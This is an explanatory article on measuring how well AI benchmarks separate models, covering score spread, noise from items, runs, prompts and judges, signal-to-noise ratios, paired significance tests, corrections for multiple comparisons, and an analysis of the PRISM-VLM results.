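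Many current models also let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. Park and Kim ran every model at the lowest setting its developer offered, because developers offer different settings and longer reasoning would mix differences in effort with differences between models. This rule is sensible, but the conditions still weren't identical, since most of the commercial models with such a setting ran with reasoning off, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano ran at a setting called minimal. The results also apply only to cheap, fast use. Extra reasoning may help some models more than others, so a company that plans to run models at high effort needs scores from that setting. If a table lists one model at three effort levels, it is usually best to keep only the level that matches the intended use, because otherwise part of the spread comes from letting the same model reason for longer.

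### Near-duplicate models

Leaderboards often contain several versions of essentially the same model. Adding another version changes the range only if it scores above or below every other model, but it can greatly change measures that average over the whole pool.

Adding three lightly modified copies of M1 to the worked example, each with exactly M1's scores, lowers suite A's mean absolute difference from 21.4 points to 16.1. Suite B's stays at 16.4, so B now has the larger value. Adding three copies of M7 instead raises suite A's to 30.5, while suite B's changes only slightly, to 16.2. The ranges stay at 57 points for A and 37 for B in both cases. Suite A is more sensitive because it has a tight group of high scores and two much lower ones, and the copies change the share of models in each group.

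Real pools contain a lot of this repetition. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analyzed more than 8,400 model evaluations from only about 700 model families. In Park and Kim's commercial pool, 13 of the 17 models come from OpenAI and Google. Models from one developer aren't necessarily near-duplicates, and the OpenAI models in this pool differ by up to 18 points on AI2D. Still, it is worth repeating the calculation with one model per family to see whether the result holds.

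A pool can also become more uniform without containing any copies. Sha and Zhao studied 134 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and found that the average correlation between two agents' results rose from 0.43 among early agents to 0.55 among later ones. They also measured how many independent ways the benchmark distinguished the agents, which they call effective dimensionality. Adding one randomly chosen early agent to the later group raised this number in 86% of trials. They conclude that much of the benchmark's apparent decline reflects similarity among the agents and could be reversed. But some of the decline occurred because the later agents solved far more of the tasks. It disappeared on the 70 tasks where the variation in results had stayed about the same.

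### Agreement between benchmarks

Benchmark developers often show that a new benchmark ranks models in much the same order as an established one, as evidence that both measure the same ability. A wide spread of scores is of little value if the benchmark ranks the models in the wrong order. Like spread, the agreement between two benchmarks' rankings depends on which models are included.

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 40 benchmarks using over 200 models, and measured agreement with a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. The agreement between LM Arena and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models used. Agreement was consistently lower among models with adjacent ranks than among models drawn at random, and the top three models were almost never the same across benchmarks. Almost any test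 can rank a very strong model above a very weak one, so a broad pool of models makes benchmarks appear to agree more, and makes each one appear better at separating models.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, sampling them at random from the full variety available, and also reporting the agreement for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. In their data, using more models and sampling them at random reduced the standard deviation of the agreement results from 0.31 to 0.20. The models and benchmarks are now old, but the statistical argument does not depend on them.

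Sha and Zhao report a case where the choice of models changes the sign of a correlation. Across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, had a rank correlation of about +0.5 with scores on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories. In a subset of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64. Someone who saw only the subset might conclude that getting better at mathematics makes a model worse at reasoning about stories.

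Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size, since the full leaderboard includes many small models that do badly on both tests. But after they adjusted for size, the correlation was still +0.32 in the full pool and −0.63 in the subset, which suggests that size is not the main explanation. How the 188 models in the subset were selected seems at least as important. The subset contained only models with publicly available scores on each part of the benchmarks, so missing scores in effect determined which models were included, and well-known models were overrepresented.

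Some relationships between benchmarks hold even when the pool of models changes. Sha and Zhao examined seven pools, and the rank correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro, two broad tests of reasoning and knowledge, stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all of them. A result that holds in several different pools is much better evidence about the benchmarks themselves than a result from a single pool.

The same applies to test items chosen because they separate a particular set of models. Those items will show a wide spread on those models, so a fair test uses other models. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used results from the Qwen3 family to select a small subset of each of six benchmarks, then checked the subsets on Qwen2.5 models and on a pool of models from different families. For all six, the subset still separated models better on average than the full benchmark did. The mixed-family result is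 more persuasive because Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer.

### A procedure for choosing the pool

The pool should match the decision the spread is meant to inform. A company that will buy one of five leading models should use those five, even though so few models give an unstable range. A developer comparing ways to train a small model should use models trained on a similar budget. A general claim that one suite separates models better than another needs a broad pool, and the comparison should be repeated with only the strongest models. It is best to choose the models before looking at the spreads, for the same reason as with the measure.

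The next step is to remove every model that lacks a score on either suite, or whose scores come from different versions or settings, and to report how many remain. There is no agreed minimum. Perlitz and colleagues did not calculate agreement with fewer than five shared models, and they recommend at least ten. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which compares how benchmarks rank the models they share, does not count a pair with fewer than twenty shared models as evidence either way. The only negative correlation it found was between two mathematics benchmarks that shared eleven models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou advise keeping the set of models fixed when using their discriminability index. They also give a comparison based on only three models. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro span 3.9 points on MATH-500 and 59 on one of the ProofGrid tasks. This is a fair illustration because the contrast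 is large and the models are the same, but it is weak evidence of how the two tests would compare over a wider pool.

Finally, one should recalculate the spread with each model left out in turn. In the worked example, suite A's range is 56 points without M1, 27 without M7, and 57 when any other model is left out. Suite B's is 30 without M1, 32 without M7, and 37 otherwise. Suite A has the wider range unless M7 is left out.

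Leaving out one model at a time can miss a weakness that several models share. If M6 also scored 40 on suite A, removing M7 would leave the range at 57, and the result would look secure. Leaving out whole groups, such as the weakest tier or all the models from one developer, is therefore a useful additional check. In Park and Kim's commercial pool, removing OpenAI's seven models doesn't change the order of the five older benchmarks. Removing Google's six models moves GQA from third place to first, with a range of 20 points, and ScienceQA from second to fourth, with 16.

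## Comparing the spread with measurement noise

The calculations so far treat each score as exact, but a model's score would change somewhat with different questions, another run on the same questions, or a differently worded prompt. This noise makes scores differ even when the models are equally good, so a spread is evidence that the benchmark separates models only if it is clearly wider than noise alone would produce.

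### Sources of noise

Almost every benchmark score contains noise from the choice of items and from the model's answers, since language models choose their words partly at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Their variances add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

On a benchmark that marks one answer per question as right or wrong, the standard error √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) already covers the noise from both the choice of questions and the model's answers. Suppose a model scores 50%. If it always gets the same half of the questions right, all the noise comes from the choice of questions, and asking them again would not change the score. If it has an even chance on every question, all the noise comes from its answers, and averaging over many attempts would remove it. The formula gives the same standard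 error in both cases.

Someone who only wants to know which model does best on these exact questions can ignore data noise, but anyone making a claim about underlying ability has to account for it. For this reason, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, treats benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy as separate quantities.

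Running the same system repeatedly shows its prediction noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models, each in two agent frameworks and at two temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are). They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the variation. A leaderboard that listed ten such runs as ten different agents could therefore show a range of 6 points even though the agents were identical. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports the same team's estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

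Prompt wording is another source of noise. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on prompts with typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other changes that left the correct answer the same. A single change altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. Stray characters around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score across six multiple-choice benchmarks by as much as 21.6 points, but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by only 1.9. A pool containing both models would have a much wider range of scores with these prompts than with clean ones.

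Many of these changes deliberately damage the prompt, so they probably exaggerate the effect of choosing between two sensible prompts. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that average accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. A prompt that raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the spread.

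Larger changes to the test format can reverse most of a ranking. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared six small Norwegian models that differed only in their training text. One set-up scored the full text of each possible answer and counted correct choices. The other listed lettered options, used the probability of the correct letter as the score, and combined the tasks differently. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was −0.6, so only 3 of the 15 pairs of models had the same order in both.

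On many benchmarks, another language model grades the answers, and the choice of grader also affects the scores. Messing had three models judge 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' average verdicts accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the mean safety score, and disagreements over particular responses for another 16.7%. Only adding judges, not items, reduces the part that comes from a judge's general strictness. In this application and another on political ideology, standard errors that ignored such effects were 53% to 70% too small. The problem is less serious for a spread than for a single score, since a judge that is equally strict with every model lowers all the scores together. It matters most when a table combines scores from different judges.

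Another source of noise is that a model's score can rise or fall during training from one saved copy, or checkpoint, to the next. Heineman and colleagues found that the scores of a one-billion-parameter model on the harder part of ARC had a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints. Training the same model again also changes its score. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values. The standard deviation of their scores was 1.1 points on HumanEval and 0.2 on HellaSwag. The standard errors from the limited number of items were about twice as large, at 2.0 and 0.5 points. Training noise alone can understate the uncertainty because all ten models were tested on the same items.

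### The range that noise alone produces

The constant d₂, which gives the expected range of a pool in standard deviations, also gives the range to expect from models that don't differ at all:

expected range from noise = d₂ × standard error × √(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. Take ten equally able models that each have an 80% chance of answering an item correctly, on a benchmark of 500 items. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points. With independent errors, the expected range is 3.078 × 1.8, or about 5.5 points.

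When models take the same items, though, their errors are correlated. A set of items that happens to be hard for one model is usually hard for the others, and this shared error moves all the scores together without widening the range. If the correlation is 0.5, the expected range falls to about 3.9 points.

A correlation of ρ = 0.5 is realistic for models of similar ability. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two equally accurate models, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of one score, so the two variances are equal when ρ is 0.5.

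The expected range from noise, in points, is as follows for models at 80%. The figures in brackets assume a correlation of 0.5.

| Items | Standard error | 5 models | 10 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 9.3 (6.6) | 12.3 (8.7) | 14.9 (10.6) |
| 500 | 1.8 | 4.2 (2.9) | 5.5 (3.9) | 6.7 (4.7) |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.9 (2.1) | 3.9 (2.8) | 4.7 (3.3) |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 1.3 (0.9) | 1.7 (1.2) | 2.1 (1.5) |

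These are averages, and noise often produces a wider range. Ten equally able models tested on 500 items would have a range above 8.0 points about one time in twenty if their errors were independent, or above 5.7 points if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. It is sensible to rule out noise only when the observed range exceeds this one-in-twenty limit.

The Mantis benchmark on the PRISM-VLM leaderboard is a borderline case. It has only 205 items, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. For the 17 commercial models, noise alone would produce an average range of 12.4 points if the errors were independent, or 8.8 if they had a correlation of 0.5. Noise would produce a range above 16.9 or 12.0 points, respectively, only one time in twenty, so the observed range of 15.6 points exceeds the limit only if the errors are correlated. The mean absolute difference is clearer evidence,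 at 6.6 points compared with the 3.9 or so that noise alone would produce even with independent errors. The models therefore differ on Mantis, but noise accounts for a considerable part of the spread.

Noise also inflates the spread when most of it reflects real differences between models. If errors are independent, the variance of the observed scores is roughly the variance of the true scores plus the noise variance. For example, if scores on a 500-item benchmark have a standard deviation of 3.0 points and each has a standard error of 1.8 points, the standard deviation of the true scores is about √(3.0² − 1.8²), or 2.4 points. Scores on smaller benchmarks are noisier, so comparing raw spread favours those benchmarks. Keeping only a random tenth of a benchmark's items would usually increase the range of scores but make the benchmark worse at separating models.

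### The *Signal and Noise* study

Dividing the spread by the noise gives a signal-to-noise ratio. Heineman and colleagues tested whether this ratio predicts how useful a benchmark is to developers. Developers often train small models on several candidate collections of text, or corpora, and then use the corpus that gave the best small model to train a large one. This works only if the ranking of the small models holds at the larger size. Their measure of success is

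decision accuracy = share of pairs ranked the same way at small and large scale.

Random guessing would give a decision accuracy of 50%. Kendall's tau equals twice the decision accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6.

Heineman and colleagues studied 30 benchmarks and 465 models, many of them checkpoints or small variants. For the main test, they trained models on 25 corpora at several sizes and checked how well rankings of models with 60 million to 750 million parameters predicted the ranking at one billion. They measured signal as the relative dispersion of the 25 small models' final scores. To measure noise, they took the standard deviation of each model's scores over its last five checkpoints, divided it by the mean of those scores, and averaged the results over the 25 models.

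Neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with decision accuracy across benchmarks. The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.791, accounting for about 63% of the variation. Noise alone did correlate with extrapolation error (R = 0.653), as benchmarks with noisier scores tended to have larger errors when the researchers used small models to predict the score of a 13-billion-parameter model.

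It makes sense that the ratio works better than either part, since benchmarks with similar spread can differ in noise. CommonsenseQA and MMLU had almost the same relative dispersion among the small models, 0.056 and 0.054, but CommonsenseQA had more than twice as much noise, which made its rankings less stable. The contrast is greater between HellaSwag and Minerva MATH in the pools matched by training compute, where spread alone would have favoured Minerva MATH at both the smallest and largest scales. In the smallest-scale pool, Minerva MATH has about three times the relative dispersion of HellaSwag but about 50 times the noise, so its ratio is 2.3, compared with 39.8 for HellaSwag. In the largest-scale pool, Minerva MATH has the slightly higher ratio, 10.2 to 8.2.

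A ratio, like a range, has to be compared with what noise alone would produce. If eight equally able models, the minimum for a matched pool, had equally noisy scores, their expected range would be 2.8 standard deviations, giving a ratio of about 2.8. In the 13-billion-parameter pool, the ratios are only 1.2 for BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and 1.7 for SocialIQA (questions about social situations), so neither benchmark shows more spread there than expected by chance.

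### Which measure of spread works best in the ratio

Heineman and colleagues repeated the analysis with more than twenty measures of spread. The share of variation in decision accuracy that the ratio accounted for (R²) depended on the measure:

| Measure of spread in the ratio | R² |
|---|---|
| Relative dispersion | 0.569 |
| Relative standard deviation | 0.566 |
| Mean absolute difference divided by the mean | 0.546 |
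| Interquartile range (middle half of the scores) | 0.484 |
| Raw range | 0.457 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.094 |
| Range after rescaling each benchmark | 0.037 |

The value for relative dispersion is slightly below the 0.626 in the main analysis. The first three measures are practically tied, so the comparison is weak evidence for choosing relative dispersion over the coefficient of variation. The Gini coefficient's low R² is odd. By the paper's formulas, the Gini coefficient is a constant multiple of the mean absolute difference divided by the mean, so the two should have the same R². One of the calculations probably differs from its formula.

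Rescaling explains the last row. If every benchmark is rescaled so that the worst model in the pool gets 0 and the best gets 1, the range is 1 on every benchmark, whether it was originally 4 points or 40. The signal no longer contains any information, so the ratio depends only on the noise. Rescaling does no harm if the same factor is applied to the noise, because the factor cancels.

The mean also nearly cancels out of the main version of the ratio, because both the range and the noise are relative to an average score. The ratio is therefore roughly the range in points divided by the standard deviation between checkpoints in points. It depends much less than relative dispersion does on how hard the test is, or on whether the scores are accuracies or error rates. The raw range may have had a lower R² only because the researchers divided it by a noise measure that was still relative to the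 mean. If so, the lower R² is weak evidence against using the range in points.

### Ways to raise the ratio

Adding items can reduce noise. Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets of six benchmarks and found that the ratio of spread to noise improved up to about 1,000 items, after which some benchmarks gained little. A 1,000-item subset of the easier part of ARC had higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU, which has about ten times as many items. Even 300 items from that part of ARC had less checkpoint noise than a set of more than 30,000 questions written by a language model.

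Adding items beyond 1,000 still reduces the standard error from item sampling, which falls from 1.3 points at 1,000 items to 0.4 at 10,000 for a model scoring 80%. Checkpoint noise levels off, probably because a small change in the model can alter many answers in the same direction, and such changes don't average out. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a later family of open models, describes how its developers used the ratio to revise an evaluation suite. After the analysis, they replaced their 1,000-item subsets with full test sets where they could. They also dropped BoolQ, because models tended to swing between favouring "yes" and "no".

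Removing noisy parts of a benchmark can also help. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's subjects by their ratios and added them one at a time, starting with the highest. A subset of 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test, and selecting subjects this way raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. On the machine-written benchmark, a subset of 6 topics had a higher ratio, and decision accuracy rose by 5 points. These gains may be smaller with other models, since the subsets were chosen and tested using the same collection of models. A test of 16 subjects also covers less than MMLU was designed to cover.

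The paper suggests that low ratios may be a sign of bad questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, 10 are among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. But MMLU has 57 subjects, so chance alone would put about 7 in both groups, and the excess of 3 is weak evidence.

Changing the scoring rule had much larger effects. Instead of counting correct answers, researchers can measure the probability that a model assigns to the text of the correct answer. For small models on Minerva MATH, this raised the ratio from 1.9 to 88.6 and decision accuracy from 51% to 90%. These models solve so few of the problems that their accuracy is mostly luck, but the probabilities still show gradual improvement. This method requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

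### How far the result applies

The evidence for the ratio comes from base models in development. All the models in the main test are small, and they differ in their training text. Finished commercial models also differ in size, instruction training and reasoning effort, and outsiders usually can't test their checkpoints. A high ratio among small base models therefore doesn't guarantee that a benchmark separates today's leading models.

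Wang objects more generally that checkpoint noise omits data noise, since every checkpoint answers the same items. Heineman and colleagues reply that some benchmarks, such as BoolQ, have little data noise but large swings between checkpoints, which only a measure of training noise can detect. Both points are correct. Decision accuracy compares small and large models on the same items, so it can't reveal an unrepresentative choice of items. The study shows that the ratio helps predict whether a ranking will hold for larger models on the same test, but the ranking might not hold on a different test of the same ability.

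The only test on finished models was small. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open models play five game-theory games against each other. They defined noise as the variation between repeated plays, and decision accuracy as the share of model pairs that a small number of plays ranked the same way as 300 plays did. With at least 75 plays, the correlation between the ratio and decision accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85, close to the original result. But with only five games, a correlation that high could easily arise by chance. The test was also less demanding than the original, because it checked whether more plays of the same game confirm a ranking, which a large gap relative to the noise almost guarantees.

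The two extremes among the games still illustrate the idea. In a game about setting production levels, the models' average scores ran from 7.8 to 48.9 out of 100, and 20 plays were enough to rank 95% of pairs correctly. In a game about dividing troops between battlefields, nearly all the models spread their troops evenly and scored between 48.5 and 50.6, and it took 200 plays to rank pairs that accurately.

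Ratios from different papers are often not comparable. Mammadli and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of a single play, which gives ratios of 0.5 to 0.6 for three of the games. Averaging 300 plays cuts that noise by a factor of about 17, so a ratio below 1 on their scale doesn't mean that noise hides the differences. Other papers use the name "signal-to-noise ratio" for a measure that doesn't involve a spread between models. Madaan and colleagues divide the mean score of one kind of model by its standard deviation across training runs. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese language models, does the same across one model's checkpoints. A benchmark can score high on this measure without separating any models. In Madaan and colleagues' results, MMLU has a ratio of 52 although the models score 25.9%, barely above the 25% that guessing would give.

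For finished models, the most practical comparison is the observed range divided by the range expected from noise. In the worked example, with a correlation of 0.5, the range of all seven models is about 31 times the noise range on suite A and 13 times on suite B. Among the top five, it is 2.8 times on A and 9.4 times on B. Suite A's 3-point range among the top five is probably more than noise, but it doesn't establish which of two neighbouring models is better.

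## Counting the pairs of models a benchmark can tell apart

The range of suite A, from 97% down to 40%, doesn't show where the other five models lie. If all five had scored 97%, the suite would separate only the six pairs that include M7. If the seven scores had been evenly spaced, it would separate all 21 pairs. A more direct measure of discrimination is to count the pairs:

pairwise separation = pairs whose score difference passes a statistical test / all pairs.

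The simplest test treats the two scores as independent. At the 95% level, it separates two models if

gap > 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of their scores. Two equally good models would differ by this much only about one time in twenty. On suite A, M1 and M2 are 1 point apart but would have to be 1.6 points apart to pass. M1 and M4 are 2 points apart and need only 1.7. Scores on suite B are closer to 50%, where the standard error is larger, so M3 and M4 need a gap of 4.4 points there. Their gap is 5.

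| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 57 | 37 |
| Pairs separated | 15 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Pairs separated among the top five | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Suite B separates more pairs although its range is 20 points narrower. Of the 15 pairs that A separates, 11 include M6 or M7.

Two models that the test can't separate aren't necessarily equal. On suite A, the test doesn't separate M1 from M2 or M2 from M4, but it separates M1 from M4. If M1 equaled M2 and M2 equaled M4, M1 would also equal M4.

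### Models that answered the same items

Usually all the models take the same items, and a test that compares them item by item is more sensitive. When both models get an item right, or both get it wrong, the item doesn't favour either. Only the disagreements matter. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, counts the items that only the first model got right (*b*) and those that only the second got right (*c*). If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin, and

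*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

should lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. With few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

Cuadron and Gupta publish these counts for their coding benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 187 of the 280 chains and Claude Opus 5 completed 170, a gap of 6.1 points. The two had the same result on 221 chains. Of the other 59, Opus 5.5 alone completed 38 and Opus 5 alone completed 21, so *z* is 17/√59, or 2.2. The exact version of the test gives *p* = 0.036, where *p* is the probability of a split at least this uneven between equally good models. An unpaired test on the same two totals gives *p* = 0.16. Across all 45 pairs of agents, the paired test separates 26 and the unpaired test separates 20.

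The score gap needed to tell two models apart depends on how often they disagree. GLM-5.3-Flash leads Kimi K3 by 5.7 points, and the difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.044). Claude Fable 5 has a larger lead over Kimi K3, 6.4 points, but it narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.054) because those two models disagree on 78 chains, compared with 56 for the first pair.

McNemar's test requires answers that are simply right or wrong. For partial credit or a composite score, one can use a paired bootstrap:

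1. Draw a random sample of items with replacement, as many as the benchmark contains.
2. Score both models on that sample and record the gap.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Count the pair as separated if the middle 95% of the gaps excludes zero.

Both models must be scored on the same bootstrap sample each time. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting time series, gives bootstrap intervals only for comparisons between models, because an interval around each model's own score does not account for the correlation between models.

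If the items come in related groups, the bootstrap should draw whole groups. The 280 chains come from 140 software projects, so Cuadron and Gupta also resampled by project. This again separated 26 pairs, but not exactly the same ones, since the interval for Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 now reached zero.

Using a paired test usually matters more than which one is used. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated five versions of the paired test on 500 items, and all had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%.

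A paired test needs fewer items than an unpaired one because it removes the noise that the models share. The variance of the measured gap between two equally accurate models is proportional to 1 − ρ, where ρ is again the correlation between their results, and an unpaired test in effect sets ρ to zero. With a correlation of 0.5, a paired test needs half as many items as an unpaired one. In Kotawala's data, the unpaired formula required 1.33 to 5.39 times as many items as the paired one, with a median of 2.15.

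Kotawala also warns of a mistake that is easy to make with common sample-size calculators. Detecting a difference between 65% and 60% with a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 takes 1,028 items. G\*Power and R's pwr package both give 736 items per model for the unpaired case. Multiplying that by 1 − ρ to adjust for pairing gives 515, about half the number needed.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A pool of 42 models has 861 pairs. If all 42 were equally good, a test at the 5% level would still separate about 43 pairs on average. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by counting a pair as separated only if its *p* is below 0.05/*m*, where *m* is the number of pairs. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest *p* with 0.05/*m*, the next smallest with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. Both methods keep the chance of even one false separation at 5% or less. The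 Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient, since it limits only the expected share of false separations among the pairs that pass.

In the worked example, Holm's method reduces the number of pairs suite A separates from 15 to 12, and M1 and M5 are the only pair still separated among the top five. All 21 of suite B's pairs remain separated. If the models' results had a correlation of 0.5, a paired test would still separate all 15 of suite A's pairs after the correction.

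Real leaderboards can lose far more pairs to correction for multiple comparisons. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, applied McNemar's test to the thirty best entries on SWE-bench Verified, whose scores span 8.8 points. The test separated 194 of the 435 pairs before Holm's correction and 41 after it. It separated none of the 29 pairs of adjacent entries, even without correction. Adjacent entries typically differed by one task in their totals but had different outcomes on about 61 tasks. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reports that the bootstrap separated none of the 45 pairs in the top ten when every software project had equal weight and all the pairs were treated as one family of comparisons.

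The same test finds many differences when there are more items and the models vary more. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks, Liu and colleagues separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs among entries whose scores span 52.4 points.

They also removed the tasks on Verified that all of the top twenty entries solved or that none did. This left 209 of the 500 tasks and widened the range of the top thirty from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but McNemar's test still could not tell any neighbouring models apart. The test uses only the tasks on which two models differ, so removing tasks on which they agree can't help it separate them. This result is strong evidence against treating a wider range as better discrimination.

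The right correction for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. Comparing only two models chosen in advance requires no correction. With ten models, a claim about neighbours in the ranking involves nine comparisons, and a claim about every pair involves 45.

When a benchmark separates few neighbouring models, tiers are more accurate than a strict order. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) uses tiers for a test of 413 legal questions, on which only 2 of the 12 pairs of neighbours differed at the 5% level. Tiers can be hard to define because a model can be indistinguishable from two others that differ from each other, as with M1, M2 and M4. Liu and colleagues start a new tier whenever an entry differs significantly from the leader of the current one. This gives three tiers for the top thirty without correction and two with it. They caution that entries in the same tier aren't necessarily equal.

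### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

Whether a test can separate two models depends partly on the size of the benchmark, and one can calculate this before running any models. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that the test would detect with a chosen probability, usually 80%:

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × σ_D / √*n*,

where σ_D is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the two models. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. For models at 50% and 80% accuracy, the minimum detectable differences in percentage points are as follows. The paired columns assume a correlation of 0.5.

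| Items | 50%, unpaired | 50%, paired | 80%, unpaired | 80%, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.8 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| 500 | 8.9 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 5,000 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Kotawala applies the formula in reverse to published results. The number of items needed to detect a gap of the observed size is *n*\* = (2.80 × σ_D / gap)², and the resolution ratio is

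*q* = *n* / *n*\*.

A benchmark resolves a pair if *q* is at least 1. For one pair, *q* contains the same information as a significance test, since it equals (*z*/2.80)². But *q* is easier to interpret, because a *q* of 0.25 means the benchmark would need about four times as many items to resolve the pair.

This is a stricter standard than significance. On HellaSwag, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 points over 10,042 items. One version of McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.049 and the exact version gives 0.054, so the pair counts as separated under only the first. The pair's resolution ratio is about 0.5. A benchmark of that size would miss a true gap of 0.46 points about half the time.

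Kotawala calculated the ratio for five open models on four tasks from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gives 40 comparisons. All seven comparisons with gaps of up to 2 points were unresolved, as were four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 with larger gaps were resolved. A Bonferroni or Holm correction raised the number unresolved from 11 to 14.

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, yet 4 of the 9 pairs of neighbours in its top ten were unresolved. The number rose to 6 when Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as clusters. Questions in one subject tend to favour the same model, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The required number of items grows by a factor of

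1 + (average cluster size − 1) × correlation within clusters.

The average subject has about 859 questions, so even a small correlation has a large effect. The models ranked fourth and fifth differ by 6.6 points, and 432 independent questions would be enough to detect that. The differences between their scores have a within-subject correlation of only 0.036, which raises the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains.

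Whether to cluster the questions by subject depends on what the score is meant to represent. Clustering is needed if the score represents academic knowledge in general, because another set of subjects might favour the other model, but not if it only represents performance on more questions from the same 14 subjects in the same proportions. The count of 6 unresolved pairs is uncertain because there are only 14 clusters, and other ways of grouping the questions left between 5 and 9 pairs unresolved. Grouping the questions at random gave the original count of 4, as expected.

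The resolution ratio also depends on the observed gap, which is noisy. The noise matters most when two models nearly tie, because a slightly different sample of questions can then change *n*\* enormously. When designing a benchmark, it is better to choose the smallest gap worth detecting and calculate the number of items from that.

### The PRISM-VLM results

Park and Kim's main statistical test is a paired bootstrap with 2,000 resamples. They ran it on all 861 pairs of their 42 models, for PRISM-VLM and for each of the older benchmarks. The table below shows the results for five of the older benchmarks, with the ranges for comparison. The last column uses only as many PRISM-VLM items as the older benchmark has.

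| Benchmark | Items | Range (points) | Pairs separated | PRISM-VLM with as many items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 205 | 30.5 | 44.0% | 81.4% |
| OK-VQA | 484 | 24.2 | 57.7% | 88.4% |
| GQA | 496 | 25.2 | 57.8% | 88.3% |
| AI2D | 477 | 34.8 | 72.5% | 88.4% |
| ScienceQA | 444 | 38.1 | 74.8% | 87.8% |
| Average of all fifteen | 6,238 | 32.9 | 88.7% | – |
| PRISM-VLM | 6,238 | 65.3 | 97.0% | – |

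Across the fifteen older benchmarks, the share of separated pairs runs from 44% to 80%. Mantis shows why Park and Kim rank separation above range. It has a wider range than OK-VQA and GQA but separates far fewer pairs, because it has less than half as many items and its scores are noisier.

Separation has its own bias towards large benchmarks, because with enough items a test will separate any two models that aren't exactly equal. The comparison at equal item counts is therefore the most informative part of the table. In that comparison, PRISM-VLM's lead over ScienceQA falls from 22 points to 13, so its larger size accounts for roughly two-fifths of the original lead. Park and Kim attribute the lead to their scoring method and not to sample size. That is only partly right, though a substantial lead remains.

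This comparison still isn't quite equal, because PRISM-VLM's score combines seven tests of each item, so 444 of its items produce many more graded answers than 444 ScienceQA questions. The comparison shows that PRISM-VLM provides more information per source item, but not that it provides more per answer or per dollar of computing.

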